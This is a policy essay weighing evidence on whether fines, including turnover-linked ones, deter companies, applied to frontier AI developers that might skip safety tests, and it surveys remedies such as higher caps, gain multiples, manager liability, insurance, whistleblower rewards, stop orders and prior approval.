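If the number of companies breaking the law stayed about the same, the average offender's expected fine doubled and then fell back to where it started. Wilkinson, who works for the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, thinks the fall in prosecutions suggests that companies were trying harder. That is possible, but HSE decides which cases to bring, so the fall could equally mean that HSE was prosecuting a smaller share of offenders.

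### What deaths at work can show

In the year before the guideline, 147 people died in accidents at work, and in 2018–19, 149 did. These numbers are too small to show whether higher fines had an effect. If the underlying risk stays constant at an expected 147 deaths a year, and deaths are independent, the actual number will fall between about 123 and 171 in 19 years out of 20. Fines could have prevented one death in ten, and comparing two years would not reveal it.

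Averaging over more years would reduce the noise, but the pandemic distorts the figures from 2019/20 to 2021/22. The comparison also has to allow for a long decline in deaths. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) records 495 deaths in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26. Most of that fall came before 2016, and the death rate has declined more slowly in recent years. So there is no sign that higher fines sped up the decline, though it might have slowed even more without them. About a third of those killed are self-employed, and fines based on a large company's turnover have little bearing on many of those deaths.

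No published study appears to isolate the guideline's effect on safety. *Analysis of Penalties Imposed on Organisations for Breaching Safety and Health Regulations* (Arewa, Theophilus and colleagues, 2018) found little data on such penalties and pointed to large companies that had offended again after heavy fines. One is Merlin, which runs theme parks. A court fined it £350,000 in 2012 over a visitor's death, and another fined it £5m in 2016 after a rollercoaster crash injured 16 people. This is weak evidence against fines, since a company with many sites and millions of visitors may have a second accident even if the first fine made it more careful. *The jury is out* (Stone) reports that when a speaker asked 150 safety practitioners in 2019 whether the new fines had achieved any of the purposes of sentencing, they answered with a resounding no, though this was their opinion and not a measured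 effect.

The guideline's starting point for fines jumps when a company's turnover passes £50m, so a researcher could compare injury rates at companies just below and just above that line. If the larger fine deters, the companies above it should be slightly safer.

Even a clear result would cover only part of the problem with AI. A builder who leaves out scaffolding saves money and perhaps a few days, but does not capture the market for houses by finishing first. The builder's gain is like the €20m that the developer in the running example saved on tests, but the developer also won a lead over its rivals.

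### Inspections and fines in other countries

Researchers outside Britain have looked at injuries directly. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) assessed 43 studies in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*. According to a summary from AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, the researchers found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and equally strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not.

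Three years earlier, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) were much less sure. Their review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, covered 23 studies for Cochrane, a network best known for its strict reviews of medical treatments. They called the effect of fines "uncertain", rated the evidence as low or very low in quality, and found no usable studies of prosecutions. Only two of the 23 studies had assigned inspections to workplaces at random, and neither found a difference after a year, according to Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*.

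The reviews cover much the same period, so the disagreement is probably more about how far to trust studies without random assignment than about the facts. Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year is likely to have a better one next, even without a fine, and a careless researcher will credit the improvement to the fine.

Later work supports Tompa and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but not on the strength of the evidence. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Results varied greatly between studies, and the two newest showed a reduction of only 11%. The review also cites studies in which high penalties made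 enforcement more effective and low ones did not.

One finding in the review is that companies that had committed violations in one US state went on to commit fewer there but more in other states. This is awkward for any national regulator of AI, because a developer with laboratories in several countries could likewise respond to a fine by moving its riskiest work to another country.

### Whether the size of the fine matters as much as the chance of it

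In Becker's formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it. American mines provide an unusually direct test of this. In April 2007 the federal mine inspectorate raised its fines, and the average fine more than tripled. That October it announced that it would carry out every inspection the law required, which it had previously failed to do. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, found no fall in accidents after the fines rose. After the October announcement, accidents fell by roughly 40% at surface mines and 20% at underground ones, but only where the local office had increased its inspections by more than the median.

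The result is less clear than it looks, partly because the higher fines had only about six months to work before inspections increased. At underground mines, the unadjusted averages fell slightly further where inspections had not increased, so the result there depends on correcting for earlier trends. Fines were also already high when inspections increased, so Gmeiner and Gmeiner measured the effect of more inspections backed by larger fines. That fits Becker's formula quite well, since another inspection adds more to the expected fine when the fine is large.

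The fines were also tiny. In the government's example, a coal mine's average fine rose from $68 to $586, which is still too small to matter to a mining company. Gmeiner and Gmeiner cite a study by Li that looked only at the most serious violations in coal mines, where fines can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, and found that safety did improve.

Fines for ordinary American workplaces are not much larger. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, raised its maximum penalties by 78% in August 2016, the first increase since 1990. Some states run their own inspectorates and adopted the new maximums later than others, so the increase could make a good test. But Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, puts the average OSHA fine at about $5,000, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how companies respond to a fine of €120m.

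Watson compared workplaces that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar ones that it inspected but did not fine. Workplaces fined less than $100 per worker afterward employed about 5% more people than the unfined ones and were half as likely to close. Those fined more than $100 per worker employed about 1% fewer people and were 70% more likely to close. Watson attributes the benefit of small fines to managers often overlooking repairs that would pay for themselves until an inspection forces them to make those repairs. If so, a small fine can do good without frightening anyone. This won't help with a developer whose staff have already asked for the tests in writing, because its managers know what they are leaving out.

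Research on corporate crime in general also favours inspections. The review *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of measures against corporate crime. When authorities used a single type of measure, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies. Punitive sanctions alone did not. Combinations of measures worked most consistently. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a commentary on the review, credits regulatory inspections with much of the effect because they make companies expect to be caught.

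*Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026), a study of Australian drivers, suggests that the kind of penalty matters too. It examines an increase in speeding fines. For drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the demerit points that can cost them their licence also went up, and offences fell. At other speeds only the fine went up, with no comparable effect. The threat to the licence also encouraged evasion, as more of the drivers caught by mobile cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit said somebody else was driving. Companies may respond differently from drivers, but an AI regime that relies on enforcement alone would have no licence to take away.

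These studies are good evidence that *p* deserves at least as much attention as *F*, but poor evidence that very large fines fail, because almost none of them included any. Most also measure specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the workplace inspected. According to AWCBC, Tompa and colleagues found this much more effective than general deterrence, on which an enforcement-only regime mainly relies. The distinction matters less for frontier AI, where a regulator that fined one of five leading developers would have reached a fifth of the industry, and the other four would study the decision closely.

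### When a small fine becomes a price

In the best-known experiment on fines that backfire, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted how many parents came late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998 (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, under $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Parents paid 1,400 shekels a month for day care, so each fine added 0.7% to the monthly bill.

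Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled within a few weeks. The centres abolished the fine in week 17, but parents kept arriving late just as often. Little changed at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini gave two explanations. Before the fine, parents may have felt that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, and afterwards that they were buying a service. Or parents may have learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst penalty for lateness was mild. Until then, nobody had told them what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have feared that the centre would expel their child.

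Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that mines may likewise have treated fines as payment for the right to break the rules. The first explanation is somewhat plausible for an AI developer. Frontier developers do much of their safety testing because they have promised to and because their staff care about it. If a law set a modest fine for skipping a test, a manager could tell staff who were reluctant to skip it that the company had budgeted for the fine. But unlike a parent deciding alone, a company has lawyers and accountants who were probably comparing costs already. A criminal conviction also carries a stigma, unlike a 10-shekel charge on a bill.

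The second explanation carries over better, and it makes the Commission's first fine under Article 101 particularly important. Until that decision, a cautious developer has to allow for a fine at the 3% ceiling. If the first fine for a serious breach came to 0.1% of turnover, every developer could immediately lower its estimate of *F*. Withdrawing the fine did not undo the damage at the day-care centres, and a regulator that started low might need several much larger fines to raise those estimates again.

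The experiment tested one very small fine, so it does not show that fines in general backfire. If a centre had fined parents 500 shekels, they would presumably have arrived on time.

### Technology companies under the GDPR

The GDPR is a closer parallel, because its maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover and many of the companies it covers are in technology. No authority had imposed a fine under it when it took effect in May 2018, so the first changes in companies' behaviour were responses to the new duties and the threat of fines.

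Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, that collected visitor data on each one. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these companies, but by the end of 2018 the number had returned to its earlier level. The first large fine, €50m on Google in France, came in January 2019. The timing fits the explanation that the threat of fines worked until website owners noticed it wasn't being carried out. However, they may also have cut back in a hurry and then found lawful ways to bring the same companies back.

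Some changes lasted longer. Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store. Neither study can separate the effect of fearing fines from the effect of compliance costs. The firms probably gave up mostly data and apps that were worth little to them, as the comparison of fines and gains would predict.

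Meta had a lot to gain from personalised adverts and kept showing them after it was fined. In January 2023 Ireland's regulator fined the company €390m for relying on its contract with users to justify the adverts. Meta switched to a different legal justification in April. It did not start asking European users to consent or pay a monthly fee until November, after it had lost a case in the Court of Justice and the European Data Protection Board had ordered a ban. In May 2023 Meta also received a record €1.2bn fine and an order to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. It never had to stop, because a new agreement between the EU and the US made the transfers lawful again two months later.

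Share prices give a rough idea of whether investors think a fine matters. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford et al., 2021) found that shares fell by about 1% on average in the three days after a fine. A company worth €100bn would lose €1bn in value, more than almost any fine under the GDPR. But Meta's shares rose by about 1% on the day of its record fine. Facebook's shares also rose in July 2019, when newspapers reported that the US Federal Trade Commission would fine it $5bn for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. That fine was about 9% of the company's previous year's turnover, three times the ceiling in Article 101.

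Investors react only to news, so a rising share price may mean that they had feared something worse. The rise still suggests that a fine of 9% of turnover did not make them doubt the business. A regulator also cannot count on reputational damage to make up for a small fine. Watson cites research by Karpoff and colleagues showing that when large companies break environmental rules, their market value usually falls by only about the amount of the fine. One likely reason is that the victims of pollution are seldom the polluter's customers. Most people harmed by a dangerous AI model would not be its developer's customers either.

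Meta is probably the best guide to how a developer in a race would respond to fines, since it was protecting a very profitable activity against rivals competing for the same advertisers. It changed as little as it could after each decision, and made its largest change when a ban was coming. But Meta was defending income it already had. A developer still hoping for a lead might be easier to deter, or harder if it believes that second place is worth nothing.

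### Price-fixing cartels

For decades, the European Commission has fined companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for joining cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices. If a company makes all its sales in the rigged market and the cartel raises its profits by 10% of turnover each year, the largest possible fine takes away one year's gain. Many cartels last five years or more. Studies of cartels that authorities eventually caught estimate the chance of detection at roughly 13% to 17% a year.

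*Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (Combe and Monnier, 2011) compares the Commission's fines on 64 cartels with estimates of what the cartels had gained, and concludes that the fines were generally too low to deter. The estimates depend heavily on how far each cartel raised its prices, which is always disputed.

Repeat offending is easier to count, though experts dispute the figures too. In *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), John Connor classed nearly a fifth of the companies in international cartels between 1990 and 2009 as repeat offenders. Werden, Hammond and Barnett, who worked for the US Department of Justice, replied in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that no company convicted of price-fixing in the US since mid-1999 had fixed prices there again. They credited much of this to prison sentences for executives. Connor counted companies that had taken part in more than one cartel anywhere,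 even if the cartels overlapped, while the officials counted only those that offended again after a conviction. The officials' count is the better measure of specific deterrence, but it misses cartels that nobody discovered.

Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta found in *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (2013) that a company's shares fell by about 3% when the Commission raided its offices and by a similar amount when the Commission announced its decision. The fine explained less than a tenth of the total loss, and they attributed most of the rest to the end of the illegal profits. Investors evidently expected the company to lose far more money from ending the illegal conduct than from paying the fine.

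Cartels are easier to deter than an AI race in one respect, because a cartel depends on every member keeping the agreement. A regulator can break a cartel by persuading one member to confess, whereas slowing a race requires persuading every developer to hold back. The large fines and long record of cartel cases make them useful evidence on whether companies fear a fine of 10% of turnover, but not on whether such a fine could slow a race.

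### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest known payment over AI training data went to copyright holders rather than a regulator. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. A judge had ruled that June that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work in the worst cases. With almost 500,000 works in the case, Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70bn, so it settled for about $3,000 per work.

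This was a far heavier penalty than most turnover-linked fines. Anthropic's run rate was then a little over $5bn, so it paid more than 100 days of revenue, about ten times the ceiling in Article 101. The payment also exceeded what Anthropic had saved by not buying the books. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates, and buying that many at $30 each would have cost about $210m.

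It is unclear whether the settlement left Anthropic worse off overall, because nobody knows how much it gained from having most of the pirated books by 2022, years before it could have bought and scanned as many. In the same week as the settlement, it announced that it had raised $13bn at a valuation of $183bn. The payment was 0.8% of that valuation, which had doubled by the following April. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model.

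Anthropic changed its conduct before the settlement. By early 2024, according to the court, it had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons, and it began to buy and scan millions of printed ones. The authors did not sue until that August. This looks like general deterrence, in which the prospect of being sued was enough. But the lawful method cost a company of that size very little and did not delay its models. The settlement covers only past conduct, so Anthropic could be sued again if it went back to piracy, though it has little reason to do so now that it has the printed books.

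The effect on other developers is harder to trace. Several had signed licensing deals with publishers well before the settlement, so later deals can't be credited to it alone. The case supports both halves of the earlier comparison for a company in a race. The threat of a large penalty can move a developer to a lawful method that is almost as fast, but paying even 100 days of revenue may not hurt one whose value is growing quickly. The case offers little evidence about a duty that companies can only meet by waiting.

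### AI products under the threat of European fines

Companies have sometimes acted quickly after being threatened with a turnover-linked fine. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images on the social network X. On 12 January the UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. But Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and British ministers were talking about a ban, so the fine was only one of several threats. The change also cost xAI little, since few customers would choose a model for that feature.

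Developers have also done some of the AI Act's paperwork early. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signers could expect an easier relationship with the regulator, and signing did not delay a release, so the comparison would also predict this.

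Delayed releases seem to contradict the comparison. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 but held it back from the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator complained that it had not received a privacy assessment. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models able to handle images in the EU, because European rules were too unpredictable. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed the delay on a competition law with fines of up to 10% of turnover. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU, which suggests that these were not isolated cases.

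So companies do sometimes delay a release when they face large fines. But each of these companies delayed in one market and released its product in others. It lost some European sales for a few months, while its engineers kept working, its American customers kept paying and its rivals gained little ground. That costs much less than a four-week delay everywhere. Google and Meta were also dealing chiefly with privacy law, and Apple with a duty to make its products work with competitors' products, rather than with catastrophic risk.

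A regional delay also gives Europeans only limited protection. It can keep a chatbot from mishandling their data, but if a model helps someone abroad make a biological weapon, the disease could still reach them. To protect against that, a fine would have to make the developer run its tests before releasing the model anywhere. No developer appears to have said publicly that it postponed a worldwide release because of a possible fine.

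## Strengthening penalties that fall short

A turnover-linked fine can fail to deter if its ceiling is too low, or is tied to sales when the developer's gain comes from a rising share price. It can also fail if the regulator is unlikely to impose it or collects it years late, or if the developer could not pay a large enough fine. Existing laws and recent proposals contain remedies for all of these problems, though legislators designed few of these remedies with AI in mind.

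Suppose a breach is worth 5% of a developer's annual turnover, and the developer has a 30% chance of paying a fine. To make the breach unprofitable, the fine must exceed 5% ÷ 0.3, or about 17% of turnover, but the AI Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3%.

### Raising the percentage

Raising the percentage only solves the problem of a maximum fine that is too low. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online platforms to tackle illegal content, lets the regulator Ofcom fine a company up to £18m or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Some EU laws go further. The last column shows the minimum probability of having to pay the maximum fine that would deter the developer in the example.

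| Law | Ceiling, as a share of turnover | Chance of paying needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% | certainty is not enough |
| GDPR, upper tier | 4% | certainty is not enough |
| AI Act, prohibited uses | 7% | 71% |
| Online Safety Act | 10% | 50% |
| EU rules on insider dealing | 15% | 33% |
| EU Digital Markets Act, repeat offences | 20% | 25% |

A ceiling of 17% would be high but not unheard of. Regulators rarely impose fines near the existing ceilings, but a higher ceiling still raises the fine if the regulator calculates it as a share of the maximum. Under the European Data Protection Board's method, the fine for a highly serious breach starts at 20% of the maximum or more, which is at least 0.6% of turnover under a 3% ceiling and 2% under a 10% one. For a fine starting at the bottom of that band to reach 17% of turnover, the ceiling would have to be about 83%,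 which no legislature is likely to pass.

### Charging for something other than sales

If a developer has small sales and a very expensive model, a turnover-linked fine has a low ceiling, whatever the percentage. California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, instead based penalties on the market price of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that price for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

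If each of the three developers in the earlier comparison had spent €1bn on training its model, SB 1047 would have capped the first penalty at €100m for all of them. That is almost seven times the AI Act's €15m ceiling for the start-up with sales of €1m, but only about a hundredth of the €10.5bn ceiling for the group developer. A legislature that wanted to deter both could base the cap on training cost or turnover, whichever gave the higher figure.

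Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to basing fines on training cost, since a developer that finds a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would face a smaller fine. A fixed minimum would help. SB 1047 also reserved its penalties based on training cost for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped its tests might have paid nothing if neither occurred.

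The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of three main proposals on frontier AI in the US Congress, uses a broader measure of spending. Its July text counts everything a developer spends on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI over three years. A "large" developer has spent at least $1bn and a "very large" one at least $10bn. The bill uses this measure to decide which duties a developer has, but if fines were capped at 10% of the same spending, the cap would be at least $100m for a large developer and $1bn for a very large one. The bill also has a revenue test, so a start-up with three-year revenues below $50m is not "large" even if it has spent $20bn, and would not have to write and follow a safety framework. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted more companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes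 that the draft applied a $50m revenue test to every frontier developer, whereas state laws use a revenue test only to identify the large ones.

A fine based on a company's value would track the gain from a lead more closely than one based on sales or spending. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed that companies pay some fines in newly issued shares. If a month's lead adds 0.5% to the start-up's value and the chance of paying the fine is 30%, the state would need to take about 1.7% of its shares to offset the expected gain. The start-up would need no cash, and nobody would have to agree on the value of its unlisted shares. The new shares would dilute the holdings of safety staff who had objected as well as those of the managers who overruled them, but an ordinary fine also lowers the value of everyone's shares.

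### Multiples of the gain

US federal criminal law lets a court fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the offence, or twice what others lost. This removes the problem of the base altogether, because the fine grows with the gain. If the fine is *m* times the gain, the company complies when

*p* > 1 ÷ *m*

so a fine of twice the gain deters only a company that has more than a 50% chance of paying. At 30%, the fine would have to be 3.3 times the gain. The EU's rules on insider dealing come close, since they require national laws to allow at least three times the profit where the authorities can determine it.

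Penalties based on an offender's gain tend to fall short when part of the gain is left out, as in the prosecution of Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and prosecutors accused the company of deceiving the aviation regulator about a flight control system. They put Boeing's gain at $243.6m, the cost of the simulator training that its airline customers' pilots would otherwise have needed. That figure left out whatever Boeing had earned by getting the aircraft to market in time to compete with Airbus. Boeing eventually agreed to pay criminal penalties of exactly twice the estimated gain, or about 0.7% of its turnover in 2024. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be to count the €20m saved on tests but ignore the lead gained over competitors.

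Prosecutors have good reason to choose the smaller figure. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2012, a jury has had to find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine, and judges may not use the rule if calculating the gain would unduly complicate sentencing. A legislature could avoid these obstacles by creating a civil penalty and presuming the size of the gain. For example, it could presume that each week saved was worth a week's growth in the developer's sales, unless the developer proved that it gained less. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which has the sales records, much as the British rule makes an employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

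### Fixed sums and daily penalties

California and New York cap fines at fixed sums instead of linking them to turnover. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer can owe up to $1m per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, misstates its risks, or breaks its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 allowed $10m and $30m, but the governor, Kathy Hochul, secured lower sums when she signed it.

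Illinois has now joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law. All three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the states' shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

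Anthropic took in $1m about every eight minutes between July and September 2026. A $1m penalty can still make a developer publish a document that costs $200,000 to prepare, provided the chance of having to pay it is above 20%. But SB 53 applies the same $1m limit to a developer that skips tests it promised in its framework, and a penalty of that size does almost nothing to deter this.

A fixed sum can become large if it is due every day. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1m per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a developer breached its framework and the government found out two years later, the maximum fine for that one violation would be $730m. This partly makes up for a low chance of detection, because the maximum fine grows the longer a breach stays hidden. The developer would argue that it broke the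 law only on the day it released the model. To prevent this, the law could state that the breach continues for as long as the model is in use without the required tests.

Daily penalties do little if the regulator sets them low. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American web forum, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, but 4chan refused to pay.

Collecting the fine before the appeal is a simple remedy for late payment. A company that challenges a competition fine from the European Commission must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Provisional payment is much stronger because it removes the whole benefit of delay, while a guarantee costs the company only the bank's fee. A company that wins its appeal has lost the use of its money in the meantime, but the state can return the fine with interest, as the EU Court of Justice has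 required the Commission to do.

### Holding managers personally liable

When a company pays a fine, its managers bear little of the cost. A manager who owns 0.1% of the shares loses about €600,000 when the company pays €600m, and may have earned more than that in bonuses for releasing a model early. Managers serve prison sentences themselves, so the threat of prison also reaches those whose company has too few assets to pay a fine.

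Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes a director or manager guilty alongside the company if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and a court can ban the offender from running companies for up to 15 years. A manager who ignored a written request for further tests, as in the running example, would struggle to deny neglect.

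In a large company, a decision may have passed through several committees, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that any one person was responsible. Directors of small firms are easier to prosecute because they are often on site. British banking regulators made responsibility easier to assign by requiring banks to name a senior manager for each important area, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. An AI law could likewise require each developer to name the person who approves a release.

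The bigger difficulty for Britain is that most of the relevant managers live in California. An American court might refuse to extradite them for conduct that was legal in the United States, although the threat of prison would still make it awkward for them to visit London. American legislators could use personal liability with more confidence. US officials gave prison sentences much of the credit for ending repeat price-fixing offences, which suggests that personal liability would work.

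### Damages and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil addresses catastrophes so large that no developer could pay the damages. He proposes that courts charge developers for this risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

A simplified version shows how the sum works. Let *Q* be the chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, and *q* the chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. To make the developer bear the whole expected cost of the catastrophe, the punitive damages must be

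*D* = *Q* × *H* ÷ *q*

In the earlier pandemic example, *Q* × *H* was €300m. If the chance of a smaller accident is one in ten, the punitive damages come to €3bn, which a large developer could pay. If the chance is one in a hundred, they come to €30bn, and the judgment-proof problem returns. The method therefore works only if warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes, which may not be true for engineered diseases.

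Existing law would also limit such awards. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and American courts normally require malice or recklessness. English courts award them even more rarely, but can do so when a defendant calculated that its profit would exceed any compensation it had to pay. That describes a developer that skips its tests for money quite well. Weil accepts that his proposal would change the law. Congress is not considering his formula, but the CLAIM Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan proposed in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

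Weil would also make developers carry insurance. American nuclear operators must buy $500m of private cover for each site, and they share liability for further losses up to about $16bn. Insurance covers damages that a company could not pay itself. It also makes the company pay for part of the risk before any accident, because the insurer charges for that risk every year. In the earlier example, tests costing €20m would cut the chance of a €10bn accident from 2% to 1%. An insurer that covered the whole loss and could see the results would charge about €100m less after the tests, so even a developer with few assets would run them.

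Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to price from, and may be unable to cover the whole loss. Nuclear cover is limited for the same reason, but a policy that pays only the first few billion still gives the insurer a financial reason to inspect the laboratory. Insurance does not make fines more effective, because English courts will not normally let a company insure against a criminal penalty.

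### Paying whistleblowers

Paying employees who report skipped tests may be the surest way to raise the chance of detection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1m, and has paid out more than $2bn. Britain's competition authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels.

At the American rates of 10% to 30%, an employee whose report led to a €120m fine would receive between €12m and €36m. But the employee would be paid only if the regulator opened a case, won it and collected the fine. The chance of that is about 19% on the earlier low estimate and 65% on the high one, so the reward is worth between €2.3m and €23m on average. That could persuade an engineer whose shares are worth €1m to report, but perhaps not a senior researcher whose shares are worth €50m.

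Rewards might tempt staff to go to the regulator when telling a manager would have fixed the problem sooner. The American scheme deals with this by giving employees who report internally 120 days to go to the regulator and still be credited with the date of their internal report. The AI proposals have so far concentrated on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. SB 53 includes such protections, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists similar ones in the federal draft.

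### Ordering a developer to stop

A British inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can immediately prohibit the activity under section 22 of the 1974 Act, and an appeal does not automatically lift the ban. The Commission has a similar but less certain power over AI models. Such orders reduce the gain from a breach and raise its cost.

Write *s* for the chance of a stop order and *L* for what it costs the developer. The company complies when

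*p* × *F* + *s* × *L* > *g*

In the earlier example of a breach worth 5% of turnover, if the gain builds up evenly over a year, an order after three months removes three-quarters of it, or 3.75% of turnover. An order may also be more likely than a fine, because a regulator can often issue one before it has fully proved a breach.

| | Chance of a stop order | Cost of the order | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
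| No power to stop the model | none | none | 16.7% of turnover |
| Order after three months | 30% | 3.75% | 12.9% |
| The same order, issued more readily | 50% | 3.75% | 10.4% |
| The developer also loses ordinary profits worth 2% of turnover while it runs the tests | 50% | 5.75% | 7.1% |

The power to stop the model more than halves the fine needed and brings it under the 10% ceiling in the Online Safety Act. A stop order also avoids the need to choose a base for the fine, because even a developer with small sales loses its lead if its model is off the market while rivals release theirs.

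An order does not work in every case. If the developer has published the model's weights, people will go on running their own copies. If a thief has stolen the weights, the order protects nobody. If the danger comes from the developer's internal use of the model, a ban on sales does not prevent it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover this last case by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

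A mistaken order could cost a developer more than any fine and would also harm its customers. The same version limits that danger by having provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order there. The Secretary must also find a risk of catastrophe that is present or impending, which would be hard to show from a skipped test alone.

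A developer might also ignore the order. The civil penalty would be up to $10m per violation per day. Anthropic recently took in about $185m a day, so a company of that size could easily afford the fine alone. But wilful defiance would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, and few managers would accept that for another month of sales.

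### Requiring approval first

Prior approval is another way to address a low chance of detection, because an unlicensed release is visible to everyone, while a skipped test is hard to see from outside. If the chance of being fined for an unlicensed release is 95%, a fine of 5.3% of turnover is enough to deter a breach worth 5% of turnover to the developer. The developer could still falsify the results in its application, so the regulator would need people able to check them.

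The three US proposals of 2026 differ on approval, but according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
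| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and a power to block |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and it would let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Its sponsors promised both emergency powers and civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would take 18 months, a very long wait at the present pace of AI.

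Other American proposals would also let the government shut down or block models. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care. That combination is the closest American counterpart to a British-style general duty backed by more than fines.

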